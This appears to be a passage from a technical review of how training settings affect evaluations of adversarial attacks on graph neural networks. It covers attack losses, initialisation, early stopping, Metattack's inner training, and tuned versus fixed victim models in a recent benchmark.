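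Work on other classifiers shows that the problem occurs in practice. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) makes the scaling argument for classifiers in general and reports that PGD can fail completely at the wrong scale. According to *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022), training can correct a mistake by enlarging the weights instead of changing their direction, and the gradient may vanish if the weights keep growing. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) traces the apparent strength of one defence to a training loss that hid useful gradients, which an attacker could recover by rescaling the scores.

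Zero gradients can also occur in ordinary models with no defence. They did in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on ballot-reading systems, and the attack worked once it used the difference between the scores as its loss instead of the cross-entropy. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) also divides that difference by another difference between scores, so that the scale cancels out.

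### Attack losses on graphs

Geisler and colleagues found that cross-entropy also misdirects attacks on GNNs. When they attacked a one-layer GCN on PubMed with a budget of 1% of the links, the attack used much of its budget on nodes the model had already misclassified. In some runs the loss kept rising while accuracy recovered almost to its clean level. The effect was weaker in GCNs with two or three layers on undirected graphs, where one changed link affects several nodes.

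They compared cross-entropy with several alternatives. The Carlini–Wagner loss, which comes from work on images, ignores misclassified nodes but treats all correctly classified ones alike, so an attack may use up its budget on nodes too secure to flip. Masked cross-entropy also ignores misclassified nodes, and favours those close to the decision boundary. The tanh margin,

$$\tanh\left(\max_{c\neq y}z_c-z_y\right),$$

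where $z_c$ is the score for class $c$ before softmax, is steepest at the boundary and flattens out on both sides.

The next table gives accuracy on Cora-ML after a greedy evasion attack that could change up to 10% of the links. Geisler and colleagues computed the changes on an ordinary GCN and applied them to a model with their Soft Median defence. Clean accuracy was 82.7% for the GCN and 82.4% for the defended model.

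| Loss | GCN | Soft Median | Lead of Soft Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 73.6% | 75.3% | 1.7 points |
| Carlini–Wagner | 70.9% | 79.2% | 8.3 points |
| Masked cross-entropy | 64.1% | 76.9% | 12.8 points |
| Tanh margin | 65.3% | 73.3% | 8.0 points |

With the same trained weights and budget, replacing cross-entropy with its masked version increased the damage to the GCN from 9.1 points to 18.6. The defence seems to prevent most of the damage under masked cross-entropy but to help very little under cross-entropy.

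Masked cross-entropy hardly improved on cross-entropy in PGD attacks because PGD keeps subtracting the same amount from all its fractional link values to stay within the budget. Once a node is misclassified, the masked loss stops raising the values of the links responsible, but the subtraction continues, and after some steps the node is classified correctly again. The tanh margin avoids this by pushing nodes well past the decision boundary. Later work such as *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) adopted the tanh margin for this kind of attack.

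These results matter for training settings, which determine how many nodes the victim misclassifies and how confident it is about the rest. A cross-entropy attack wastes more of its budget on already misclassified nodes when the victim is poorly trained. The tanh margin reduces this problem but also depends on scale, because large enough weights put nearly every node on the flat part of the tanh curve.

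### Initial weights

The size of the random initial weights is a setting as well. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, a paper first presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, derived a bound on how far an attack can move a GCN's output. For changes to the links it is

$$\gamma=\epsilon\,\|X\|\,P\,(1+TP),\qquad P=2^{tT}\prod_{i=1}^{T}(p_i+2q_i).$$

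Here $\epsilon$ is the size of the change to the graph, $T$ is the number of layers and $t$ is the number of epochs. For layer $i$, $p_i$ is the norm of the initial weights and $q_i$ is the norm of the weights that training converges to. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

A change in the input can grow at each layer by at most the norm of that layer's weights, which gives the product in the bound. Each step of gradient descent can at most double the norm of the weights and add $q_i$, which gives the powers of two. The bound rises with larger initial weights and more epochs, and Ennadir and colleagues take this as a sign that both make a model more vulnerable.

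The bound is too loose to establish that. They trained for 300 epochs, so each layer contributes a factor of $2^{300}$, or about $2\times10^{90}$. They note that $2^t$ can be replaced with $(1+\eta L)^t$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change, and that this grows roughly linearly when $\eta$ is small. But the linear approximation also needs $t\eta L$ to be small. If $\eta L$ were 0.01, the factor after 300 epochs would be about 20, while the linear formula gives 4.

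The bound also limits how far the output moves, not how many predictions are wrong. Doubling all the final weights of a GCN without bias terms makes the outputs move further under attack, but the attack changes no additional node's predicted class. Evidence for the claim that initialisation affects classification under attack therefore has to come from the experiments.

Ennadir and colleagues trained two-layer GCNs with 16 hidden units and a learning rate of 0.01 on Cora and CiteSeer, ten times per setting. They drew the initial weights from Gaussian distributions with different variances and attacked with PGD and Metattack, using budgets of 10% to 40% of the links. Larger variances led to larger losses of accuracy, with gaps of 5 to 15 percentage points at budgets such as 30% and 40%. They found the same pattern when they rescaled uniform and orthogonal initial weights.

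The paper also gives two larger figures that are separate from this one. The abstract mentions gaps of up to 50% between initialisation methods, and an ordinary neural network showed a gap of around 60% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. For GIN, another GNN architecture, several common initialisation methods gave similar clean accuracy on Cora, but their accuracy diverged as the attack budget grew. Two defended models, RobustGCN and GCN-Jaccard, showed clear gaps on CiteSeer and on ACM, another graph, but only slight ones on Cora.

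The gap of 5 to 15 points probably overstates how much initialisation matters in a normal comparison. In the tests with two simpler attacks, the variance parameter ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. Glorot initialisation, a common method that sets the variance to 2 divided by the number of rows plus columns in a matrix, gives the first layer of this GCN on Cora a standard deviation of about 0.037, well below even the low end of that range. The attack budgets were also much larger than the 5% that Wu and colleagues used to test depth.

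Initial weights could still matter after hundreds of epochs. On the standard split of Cora, the gradient for the first layer depends only on the 140 labelled papers and their neighbours, roughly 700 nodes, while each paper has 1,433 word entries. Plain gradient descent without weight decay can therefore change the weights in at most about half of the directions. In the others, the initial random values remain and add noise to the scores of other papers, including any false neighbours, and larger initial values add more noise. Ennadir and colleagues don't test this explanation. If it is right, weight decay should shrink the effect.

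The initialisation method also determines how much a change in width alters the initial weight norms. The norm of a Gaussian random matrix is roughly its standard deviation times the sum of the square roots of its two dimensions. If the standard deviation stays fixed, widening a two-layer GCN on Cora from 16 to 64 hidden units raises the product of the two initial norms by about 75%. Under Glorot initialisation, the product hardly changes. Two experiments that both report testing "hidden size" could therefore differ in whether they also change the initial norms.

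### Learning rate and number of epochs

Ennadir and colleagues also tracked clean and attacked accuracy during training on Cora and CiteSeer. Clean accuracy rose and then levelled off, while attacked accuracy peaked and then declined. The last epochs therefore made the network more vulnerable and added little or nothing to its clean accuracy. They suggest stopping training at the peak in attacked accuracy. Ordinary patience-based early stopping can't directly identify that peak because it relies on accuracy or loss on clean validation nodes.

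Changing the learning rate should move the peak, since the weights move less in each epoch at a lower rate. For small values, the sharper version of the bound depends on the rate and the number of epochs only through their product $t\eta$. Halving the rate with a fixed limit of 200 epochs is then much like stopping at epoch 100 with the original rate. This is an inference from the bound, which assumes plain gradient descent, and not a measured result.

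A rate that is too low can also make a model look robust because it has learned so little. Results from Wu and colleagues show that a small loss of accuracy can be misleading, whatever its cause. On the Amazon graph, Metattack with a budget of 10% of the links lowered a GCN's accuracy from 87.0% to 60.9%, but lowered GIN's only from 29.6% to 27.4%. GIN lost about 2 points against the GCN's 26, but was far less accurate both before and after the attack. They trained both models for 200 epochs with the same dropout rate, so GIN's poor results could reflect a weakness of the model or training settings that didn't suit it.

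## Early stopping, patience and epoch limits

A limit of 200 epochs can stop one model's training before it has learned the task and let another's continue well past its best point. Early stopping is the usual remedy because it gives each model roughly as many epochs as it needs. But different criteria for deciding when performance on the validation nodes has stopped improving can produce different victim models from the same training run.

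### The algorithm and its choices

The usual version, with a loss as the monitored quantity, goes like this:

1. Set the best loss so far to infinity and a counter to zero.
2. Train for one epoch.
3. Compute the loss on the validation nodes.
4. If it is lower than the best so far, record it, save a copy of the weights and reset the counter to zero. Otherwise add one to the counter.
5. Go back to step 2, unless the counter has reached the patience or training has reached the epoch limit.
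6. Return either the weights from the last epoch or the saved copy.

The experimenter has to choose what to monitor, how often to check it, how long to wait for an improvement, where to set the epoch limit and which weights to return.

Some experimenters monitor accuracy instead of loss, and the two can favour different epochs. Suppose there are two classes and four validation nodes, and the model assigns these probabilities to the true classes at three points in training:

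| Epoch | Probability of the true class, per node | Accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.45 | 75% | 0.648 |
| 30 | 0.52, 0.52, 0.52, 0.52 | 100% | 0.654 |
| 60 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.05 | 75% | 0.828 |

Of these three, epoch 20 has the lowest loss and epoch 30 has the highest accuracy. At epoch 30 the model classifies every node correctly, but each has a classification margin of only 0.04, compared with 0.10 for the correct nodes at epoch 20. Monitoring accuracy may therefore produce a victim with more nodes near the decision boundary. Such a victim isn't necessarily easier to attack, because the overall scale of the weights also affects these margins.

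A third option is to add the weight-decay penalty to the validation loss, as Shchur and colleagues did. Suppose the cross-entropy on the validation nodes falls from 0.70 to 0.68 while the sum of squared weights rises from 100 to 150. With an L2 penalty of 0.001, the total rises from 0.80 to 0.83, so the epoch counts as a failure to improve. With a penalty of 0.0001, the total falls from 0.71 to 0.695, so it counts as an improvement. Weight decay therefore both shrinks the victim's weights and changes when its training stops.

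Another problem with accuracy is that it moves in steps. Zhang and Zitnik put 10% of Cora's nodes in the validation set, about 248 papers in their version of the graph, so the smallest possible change in accuracy is about 0.4 percentage points. Accuracy may stay the same for many epochs while the loss is still falling. They stop training if validation accuracy "does not increase for 10 consecutive epochs", which could mean ten epochs without a new best or ten epochs in a row with no rise over the epoch before. A model whose accuracy alternates between 79% and 80% will stop soon after first reaching 80% under the first reading, but will train until the epoch limit under the second.

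The frequency of checks matters because some programs count patience in checks and others in epochs. With one check every ten epochs, a patience of ten checks lasts 100 epochs. Infrequent checks can also miss the best epoch.

### The rules in use

Shchur and colleagues list the original training procedures of four architectures. The table compares these procedures with Shchur and colleagues' own standard rule and two rules from work on attacks.

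| Experiment | Monitored on the validation nodes | Training stops after | Epoch limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, original | loss | a loss above the mean of the last 10 epochs | 200 |
| GAT, original | loss and accuracy | 100 epochs with no improvement in either | 100,000 |
| MoNet, original | nothing | the limit | 3,000 on Cora, 1,000 on PubMed |
| GraphSAGE, original | nothing | the limit | 10 |
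| Shchur and colleagues, all GNNs | loss plus L2 penalty | 50 epochs with no improvement | 100,000 |
| Zhang and Zitnik | accuracy | 10 epochs with no increase | 200 |
| Ngo and colleagues, most models | loss or accuracy | 50 epochs with no improvement | 1,000 |

The original GCN rule has no patience in the usual sense. If the validation loss falls steadily from 1.00 to 0.91 over ten epochs, one noisy epoch with a loss of 0.96 ends training because it is above the ten-epoch mean of 0.955, even if the loss would have fallen again in the next epoch. With a patience of ten, the noisy epoch would only add one to the counter. Kipf and Welling's paper instead describes stopping when the loss has not decreased for ten consecutive epochs. Two researchers who claim to use "the original GCN settings" could therefore stop training at different epochs.

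Epoch limits are also not directly comparable. A GCN trained on the full graph updates its weights once per epoch, while GraphSAGE's original procedure updates them after every batch of 512 nodes. With that procedure, ten epochs on a graph with 100,000 training nodes would contain 1,960 updates.

Ngo and colleagues make two exceptions to their usual patience and epoch limit. PNA, an architecture that combines several ways of aggregating neighbours, gets a patience of 1,000 epochs and a limit of 10,000. The defence NoisyGNN keeps the usual patience of 50 but has a limit of 300, so it is the only model in the benchmark that has to stop at epoch 300 even if it is still improving. Whether this affected the results depends on how many NoisyGNN runs reached the limit.

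The paper treats the choice between monitoring loss and accuracy for early stopping as part of tuning for every model, but the reported number of configurations is too small to include it. For the surrogate GCN, the paper reports 243 configurations, which is the number of combinations of three values each for depth, hidden size, learning rate, dropout rate and weight decay. Trying both monitored quantities would have doubled this to 486. Perhaps the choice was made separately. Anyone repeating the benchmark would have to check the released code to see which quantity was used to stop each run.

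In another discrepancy, the pseudocode for model selection passes the test nodes to the training function, while the main procedure passes the validation nodes. This is probably a slip, since according to the text, model selection uses only the training and validation sets. If the code did the same, the test nodes would influence when training stops, and the results would no longer come from unseen data.

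Models with the same patience don't always have the same chance to improve before training stops. Adam, the optimiser in all three of the later experiments, normally moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step. Ngo and colleagues try learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1 for the GCN with a patience of 50. In 50 epochs a weight can therefore move by about 0.05 at the lowest rate and about 5 at the highest. At a low rate, training may stop on a flat stretch of the loss that it would cross in a few epochs at a high rate.

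A learning-rate schedule can also make the epoch limit almost irrelevant. The same benchmark halves GIN's learning rate every 50 epochs, so the rates over the whole run have about the same sum as 100 epochs at the initial rate. Raising the limit above 1,000 would therefore make hardly any difference.

### One training run, several victims

Suppose we check a model's validation loss after every epoch. It reaches 0.90 at epoch 40, stays above that until epoch 100, then falls to 0.80 at epoch 120 and never goes lower.

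| Patience | Epoch limit | Training stops at | Weights without restoring | Weights after restoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | epoch 50 | epoch 50 | epoch 40 |
| 50 | 1,000 | epoch 90 | epoch 90 | epoch 40 |
| 100 | 1,000 | epoch 220 | epoch 220 | epoch 120 |
| 100 | 200 | epoch 200 | epoch 200 | epoch 120 |

With a patience of 60 or less, training stops before the loss falls a second time. If the best weights are restored after stopping, patience values of 10 and 50 give the same model, although the second trains for 40 more epochs. Without restoring, they give different models, and neither is the best one found.

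Restoring the weights with the best validation loss matters more when the patience is long. Without this step, a patience of 100 means that the final weights come from 100 epochs after the best validation loss, unless training reaches the epoch limit first. A longer patience then makes training more likely to find a good model, but the returned weights also come from more epochs after it. Accuracy under attack may have fallen during those epochs, as it did late in training in the experiments by Ennadir and colleagues.

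Shchur and colleagues say they restore the weights with the lowest validation loss. Zhang and Zitnik give the patience and the limit but don't say which weights they keep, and Ngo and colleagues describe early stopping without making this clear. In the example, a reader who knew only that the patience was 100 and the limit 200 couldn't tell whether the victim had trained for 120 epochs or 200.

### Stopping before and after the attack

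In an evasion test, training ends before the attack begins, so the stopping rule affects the result only by determining which trained model is attacked. If the experimenter selects targets from the nodes that this model classifies correctly, a different stopping epoch may also change the targets. Comparing patience values on one fixed set of targets would avoid this.

Poisoning makes the stopping epoch depend on the attack. Ngo and colleagues train a new victim model on the altered graph and use the same validation nodes. These nodes' labels are still correct, but false links may have changed the model's predictions for them, both directly and by changing the weights. The validation curve therefore changes, and training may stop earlier or later than on the clean graph.

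Changing one link in the graph can be enough to change when training stops. Suppose the validation loss on the clean graph reaches its best value of 0.90 at epoch 40 and is 0.902 at epoch 48. With a patience of ten, training ends at epoch 50. If the altered graph lowers the loss at epoch 48 to 0.899 and leaves the rest of the curve unchanged, training ends at epoch 58 instead. If the best weights are restored, the victim's weights then come from epoch 48 instead of 40.

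Write $\theta_t(G)$ for the weights after $t$ epochs of training on the clean graph $G$, and $e(\theta,G)$ for the error of those weights on that graph. Let $G'$ be the altered graph, and let $\tau$ and $\tau'$ be the epochs whose weights the rule returns on $G$ and $G'$. The rise in error after poisoning is then

$$\begin{aligned}e(\theta_{\tau'}(G'),G')-e(\theta_\tau(G),G)={}&\big[e(\theta_\tau(G'),G')-e(\theta_\tau(G),G)\big]\\&+\big[e(\theta_{\tau'}(G'),G')-e(\theta_\tau(G'),G')\big].\end{aligned}$$

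The top line on the right gives the damage when the training length stays the same, and the bottom line gives the effect of stopping at a different epoch. Suppose the error is 16% on the clean graph, 24% after training for the same number of epochs on the poisoned graph, and 21% at the epoch the stopping rule chooses on the poisoned graph. The attack then appears to add five points of error instead of eight, because the change in stopping epoch lowers the error by three. The change can also make the attack appear more damaging, if the poisoned graph makes the rule choose a worse epoch.

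Fixing the training length removes this second effect. *Surrogate Representation Learning with Isometric Mapping for Gray-box Graph Adversarial Attacks (2021)*, which tests global poisoning attacks, keeps the victim's architecture, training duration and optimisation the same in all experiments under one setup. This gives a cleaner comparison between attacks on that victim, but the fixed duration may not suit every architecture or match practice, where early stopping is common.

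Early stopping might even act as a weak defence against global poisoning. A global attack alters links throughout the graph and affects many validation nodes, so validation accuracy is some guide to accuracy on the attacked test nodes. Stopping when validation accuracy peaks could avoid some of the damage from later epochs. Validation accuracy is a much poorer guide under a targeted attack, which affects few validation nodes. If every node has four links and no neighbourhoods overlap, one false link directly affects a two-layer GCN's predictions for about 34 nodes, and a 10% validation set would contain only three or four of them.

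The attacker can also target the validation nodes. One version of Metattack tries to raise the loss on all unlabelled nodes, using the surrogate's predictions in place of their labels. If the attacker treats the validation nodes as unlabelled, the attack also targets the metric used for early stopping. It is hard to predict whether this makes training stop too early or too late.

### Metattack's simulated training

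Metattack involves a second training length, because it simulates the victim's training in order to estimate what a change to the graph would do. Zügner and Günnemann illustrate the method with plain gradient descent. Starting from weights $\theta_0$, the surrogate takes $T$ steps

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t,G),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $L_{\text{train}}$ is the loss on the training nodes. The attacker then computes how a change in each link would alter the loss after the last step. A link affects that loss directly, through the graph, and indirectly, through the weights. To find the indirect effect, the attacker works back through all $T$ steps:

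$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dG}=\frac{d\theta_t}{dG}-\alpha\,\frac{d}{dG}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t,G).$$

According to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs (2020)*, the attack's inner training usually runs for a fixed number of steps, without early stopping. Backpropagating through these steps takes a lot of time and memory, as Zügner and Günnemann point out, so an attacker may simulate fewer steps than the victim's training uses.

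A mismatch can make the attack choose the wrong link. Suppose a false link shifts the value that one of the victim's weights would eventually reach by an amount $s$, and that each training step covers a fraction $r$ of the remaining distance. After $t$ steps the weight has shifted by

$$s\left(1-(1-r)^t\right).$$

Link A has $s=1$ and $r=0.1$, so its effect is small but appears quickly. Link B has $s=2$ and $r=0.01$, so its effect is larger but slower. If damage is proportional to the shift, the two links compare as follows:

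| Training steps | Damage from link A | Damage from link B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| 40 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| 120 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 1.73 |

An attacker who simulates 30 steps would pick link A. This is the better choice against a victim whose weights come from epoch 40, as in the earlier example with a patience of ten and restored weights. With a patience of 100, the weights come from epoch 120, and link B would do 40% more damage than link A. Link A would do almost equal damage to the two victims, although the one that trained for longer is more vulnerable to an attack designed for it.

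Zügner and Günnemann also consider approximations that need less computation. One trains the surrogate for $T$ steps, then treats its weights as fixed when computing the gradient. This would give both links in this example a gradient of zero, because their only effect is through the weights. Another sums the gradients from every training step, treating the weights as fixed each time. This covers a range of training lengths but still leaves out the links' effect on the weights.

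Setting $T$ to the victim's number of epochs wouldn't remove the mismatch. The surrogate is a linear GCN trained with plain gradient descent, while the victim usually trains with Adam, whose steps move the weights by a different amount. A grey-box attacker also doesn't know the victim's patience. *Surrogate Representation Learning with Isometric Mapping for Gray-box Graph Adversarial Attacks* argues that unknown initial weights and training details make it impossible to simulate the victim, even when the attacker knows its architecture. An exact simulation is out of reach, but an attack can work without one. An experimenter can still test several values of $T$ to see whether a victim's apparent robustness depends on it.

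### Evidence on patience alone

None of the attack and defence studies discussed so far varies only the patience and measures the errors under attack. Ennadir and colleagues come closest by tracking accuracy under attack across epochs. Their results show that the stopping epoch can matter, but not how often two common stopping rules would choose epochs with different results.

Such an experiment would take little compute for evasion attacks. Patience only determines when training stops, so one long run with the weights saved after every epoch contains the outcome of every patience value. The same run also covers different monitored quantities, with or without restoring the best weights. The GCN with 16 hidden units has 23,040 weights on Cora, so 1,000 saved copies would take about 92 megabytes. In a grey-box test, the experimenter could use the same altered graphs against every copy, because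 the attack doesn't depend on the victim model.

Poisoning requires a separate long training run for each altered graph. For a global attack, this means one run per attack, split and random seed, which is still manageable. A targeted attack with 750 scores requires 750 long runs.

Without such tests, clean accuracy can help distinguish a vulnerable model from a badly stopped one. Zhang and Zitnik report that a GCN reached 82.6% on clean Cora without GNNGuard and 81.7% with it, so their short patience of ten doesn't seem to have stopped either model far too soon. They don't give the clean accuracy of the rival defences, so stopping too early may have contributed to RobustGCN's poor result.

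## Fixed settings or a tuned victim

An experimenter who suspects that poor training has distorted a result can tune the victim's settings before running any attack. Few attack papers report doing this. Ngo and colleagues tuned every victim, then repeated part of their evaluation with fixed settings to measure the effect of tuning. Tuning changed the results considerably, but the direction of the change depended on the attack, the victim and the dataset.

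### The case for each

Fixed settings save computation, isolate the effect of the attack and make an experiment easy to repeat. Tuning takes more computation, but if the experimenter tunes the victim once per split and runs every attack against that tuned victim, any difference in results still comes from the attacks. This stops being true only if the experimenter tunes the victim separately for each attack. A tuned experiment is also repeatable if the experimenter publishes the splits and the chosen settings.

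The case for tuning is that it tests a model somebody might use. A company building a fraud detector would probably compare several configurations on held-out data and deploy the best one. An attack that works only on the rejected configurations poses little danger to the company.

But tuning also requires an arbitrary choice of which settings to search. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, the grid for the GCN starts at 32 hidden units, so the search could not have returned the standard model, which has 16. The amount of tuning is arbitrary too. A company might try ten configurations or a thousand, and could end up with a different model in each case.

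### The benchmark's procedure

Ngo and colleagues tested six published attacks and a simple baseline of their own, L1D-RND, which needs no surrogate. For each change, the baseline randomly either links the target to a well-connected node or removes one of the target's links. The victims were four undefended models (GCN, GIN, GraphSAGE and PNA) and nine with defences. The six datasets were Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed, the Wikipedia page graphs Chameleon and Squirrel, and OGB-arXiv, a citation graph of 169,343 papers. On OGB-arXiv, only three attacks and two victims finished within the 120-hour limit.

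Tuning a GCN on Cora takes 10,935 training runs, one for each of the 2,187 configurations on each of the five clean splits. Training the final victims takes another 15, which is enough for all the evasion tests. Poisoning adds 750 runs per attack and budget, or 26,250 for seven attacks and five budgets. These counts exclude the surrogates, which Ngo and colleagues also tuned on clean data.

Selection accounts for about 29% of the runs in this count. The published breakdown gives it a much larger share, 354,501 of 453,461 runs, because it counts 15 runs for every entry in the results tables and omits the separate retraining for every target that the algorithm requires for poisoning. The breakdown also contains two errors. With those corrected, selection took 340,350 runs and evaluation 92,210. Since one search serves every attack and every budget, the computation required is a weaker objection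 to tuning than the published totals suggest, at least in a poisoning test.

Training time is a serious objection to tuning slow models. RUNG, a defence that reduces the influence of links between dissimilar nodes, took an average of 4,265 seconds to train on PubMed. At that speed, a search over its 216 configurations would take about 256 hours on a single split, more than twice the benchmark's limit. The benchmark has no PubMed results for RUNG or for GCORN, a defence that constrains the weight matrices and takes even longer to train. Requiring a full search for every model can therefore exclude slow models from the comparison.

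The printed pseudocode passes test nodes to the training function during selection. If the code does the same, those nodes could influence which configuration is chosen. They could not influence when the final victims stop training, because the main procedure trains those models from scratch with the validation nodes. Only the released code can show whether test nodes were used in selection, so the pseudocode alone is not a reason to reject the results.

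### What changed with tuning

Ngo and colleagues repeated the attacks on the four undefended victims with a fixed configuration for each. For poisoning, the next table gives the tuned victim's misclassification rate minus the fixed victim's, in percentage points, averaged over budgets of one to five links. A positive number means the attack did more damage to the tuned victim.

| Attack | GCN, Cora and CiteSeer | GIN, Cora and CiteSeer | GraphSAGE, Cora and CiteSeer | GraphSAGE, PubMed |
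|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | +2.9 | +15.3 | +10.4 | −5.9 |
| FGA | −0.6 | +8.5 | +8.5 | −9.4 |
| GOttack | −1.0 | +7.4 | +6.9 | −7.2 |
| PR-BCD | −2.8 | +7.3 | +4.7 | −8.3 |
| PGD | +6.2 | +7.0 | +8.3 | −7.2 |
| Nettack | −0.7 | +4.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| L1D-RND | +1.7 | −10.0 | −7.7 | −12.1 |

On Cora and CiteSeer, tuning made GIN and GraphSAGE more vulnerable to all six published attacks and less vulnerable to the baseline. On PubMed, it made GraphSAGE less vulnerable to the six attacks and the baseline, at every budget, in both evasion and poisoning tests. A benchmark with fixed victim settings can therefore overstate or understate an attack's strength, and no standard correction can account for this.

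The GCN changed least. This would make sense if the fixed configurations resembled the usual defaults, because Kipf and Welling chose those for a GCN. A hyperparameter search would then have had more room to improve GIN and GraphSAGE.

Individual entries vary more than these averages. Across all undefended victims, datasets and budgets, the changes range from −18.5 to +20.8 points, although the paper's text gives a somewhat narrower range. The average absolute change is 5.2 points.

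### How attacks change places

If tuning raised every attack's rate by the same amount, the order of the attacks would stay the same and the choice of a tuned or fixed victim would hardly matter for comparing them. Write $E_{\text{fixed}}(a)$ and $E_{\text{tuned}}(a)$ for the misclassification rates of attack $a$ on the two victims, and $\delta_a$ for the change from the former to the latter. Then

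$$E_{\text{tuned}}(a_1)-E_{\text{tuned}}(a_2)=\big[E_{\text{fixed}}(a_1)-E_{\text{fixed}}(a_2)\big]+(\delta_{a_1}-\delta_{a_2}).$$

The attacks swap ranks when $\delta_{a_2}-\delta_{a_1}$ exceeds the lead that $a_1$ had on the fixed victim. This can happen when both changes have the same sign, if one is much larger than the other, but it happens more easily when the signs differ because the sizes of the changes add up. For poisoning on GIN, SGA gained 15.3 points and L1D-RND lost 10.0, so on average tuning moved them 25.3 points relative to each other.

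The evasion results for GIN on Cora with a budget of one link contain a clear example. The rates for the fixed victim are the tuned rates minus the reported changes.

| Attack | Fixed GIN | Place | Tuned GIN | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOttack | 30.0% | 1 | 25.3% | 3 |
| Nettack | 29.6% | 2 | 26.5% | 2 |
| L1D-RND | 28.7% | 3 | 20.1% | 7 |
| PR-BCD | 25.3% | 4 | 27.5% | 1 |
| PGD | 25.1% | 5 | 25.1% | 4 |
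| FGA | 24.0% | 6 | 23.5% | 5 |
| SGA | 18.9% | 7 | 22.4% | 6 |

An attack that needs no model comes third against the fixed victim, almost ten points ahead of SGA, but last against the tuned one. Someone who ran only the fixed test might conclude that several published attacks are no better than informed guessing, even though all the published attacks beat this baseline when the victim is tuned. The exact ranking is less certain than it looks in the table, because the tuned rates have standard deviations of about five to seven points over the 15 runs. PR-BCD's one-point lead over Nettack, for example, could easily be chance.

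Some conclusions hold with or without tuning. Under Nettack, for example, GraphSAGE is more robust than GIN and the GCN in both cases. Averaged over the three citation graphs and five budgets, the attack's poisoning rate was 48.0% for the tuned GraphSAGE and at least 53.4% for each of the other undefended victims. Without the effect of tuning, the rate would be about 49.5% for GraphSAGE, at least 51% for GIN and about 54% or more for the GCN.

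### Effects that the comparison combines

According to the paper's appendix, the fixed runs skipped model selection for the surrogates as well as the victim, so the victim's hyperparameters alone don't explain the difference between the tuned and fixed results. A well-trained surrogate may be better at finding harmful links, so part of the six published attacks' gain on GIN and GraphSAGE could come from the attacker's better surrogate.

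L1D-RND helps to separate the two effects because it has no surrogate to tune. Its rate fell by ten points on GIN, which suggests that the tuned GIN was harder to fool, at least with this kind of change. Better surrogates might explain why the other attacks did more damage to it anyway. But each attack uses the same type of surrogate for every victim, so better surrogates should also have helped against the GCN, where four of the six attacks did slightly worse. Perhaps the fixed GCN and its fixed surrogate were so alike that changes found on the surrogate worked unusually well on the GCN, and tuning removed this advantage. Testing this would require all four combinations of tuned and fixed victims with tuned and fixed surrogates.

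The targets also differ, because they are chosen from the nodes that each victim classifies correctly. A tuned GIN and a fixed GIN are therefore attacked on different sets of 50 nodes. If tuning lets a model correctly classify some difficult nodes that it used to get wrong, those nodes can become targets, probably with thin margins. The misclassification rate may then rise even though the model is no worse at any node. Comparing the models on nodes that both classify correctly would avoid this.

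The finding that the usual shortcut changes the results still holds, since an experimenter who skips tuning normally skips it for both the victim and the surrogate and uses the resulting victim to pick targets. But because the surrogate and targets change too, the 15-point increase for SGA doesn't measure how much more vulnerable tuning makes GIN.

### Unequal searches

The benchmark runs a hyperparameter search for every model, but the searches differ greatly in size. The table lists the number of configurations searched for eight of the nine defences, along with their average misclassification rates over evasion and poisoning attacks on the citation graphs. The figures for RUNG and GCORN cover only Cora and CiteSeer.

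| Defence | Configurations | One link | Five links |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNGuard | 48 | 5.5% | 17.6% |
| RUNG | 216 | 18.8% | 33.2% |
| GARNET | 48 | 18.9% | 45.2% |
| GRAND | 4,374 | 20.3% | 40.9% |
| GCORN | 27 | 21.1% | 34.9% |
| ElasticGNN | 1,296 | 23.4% | 43.9% |
| GCN-Jaccard | 6 | 24.8% | 50.9% |
| RobustGCN | 324 | 28.8% | 55.6% |

The models with the largest grids didn't do best. GNNGuard easily beat GRAND with about a ninetieth as many configurations, so more tuning can't explain its lead. There is also no strong reason to expect models with large grids to do best, because the search selects for clean accuracy, and a more accurate model isn't necessarily more robust.

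Which settings a grid includes may matter more than how many configurations it has. GNNGuard's 48 configurations combine two depths, three hidden sizes, two learning rates, two dropout rates and two values of weight decay. They don't vary the threshold below which GNNGuard removes a link, the setting most directly connected to its defence. The grid for GRAND, which trains on randomly altered versions of the graph, includes four of GRAND's own settings with three values each, making the search 81 times larger. For RobustGCN, Ngo and colleagues kept three of the defence's own constants the same on all datasets. Tuning a defence's ordinary settings while fixing its special ones might keep it from performing at its best, but it might also prevent the search from choosing values that improve clean accuracy and reduce robustness.

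RobustGCN failed in Zhang and Zitnik's test, possibly because of unsuitable training settings. Here it had 324 configurations and was still the weakest of the eight. Poor values for the learning rate or dropout are therefore unlikely to explain its weakness, although its own constants might.

The searches for victims and surrogates were also unequal. The paper states that both use the same grids, but the GCN has nine times as many configurations when it is the victim as when it is the surrogate, because the victim's search adds batch size and the method of combining neighbours, each with three options.

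### Selecting on clean accuracy

The search chooses the configuration with the best score on clean validation nodes, but clean accuracy is a poor way to distinguish between good configurations. It also trains each configuration only once per split, so lucky initial weights can decide the winner. If 100 of the GCN's 2,187 configurations are equally good, any of them could win.

Those 100 configurations could differ a lot under attack, as GINs with different initial weights did in the tests by Ennadir and colleagues. A "tuned victim" is therefore one draw from a group of nearly equal configurations. The benchmark repeats the selection on every split, which gives up to five configurations per model and is better than relying on one default. A more informative test would attack every configuration within, say, one point of the best and report the range of misclassification rates. For grey-box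 evasion, this would take little extra compute because the search has already trained the models and the same altered graphs could be used for all of them.

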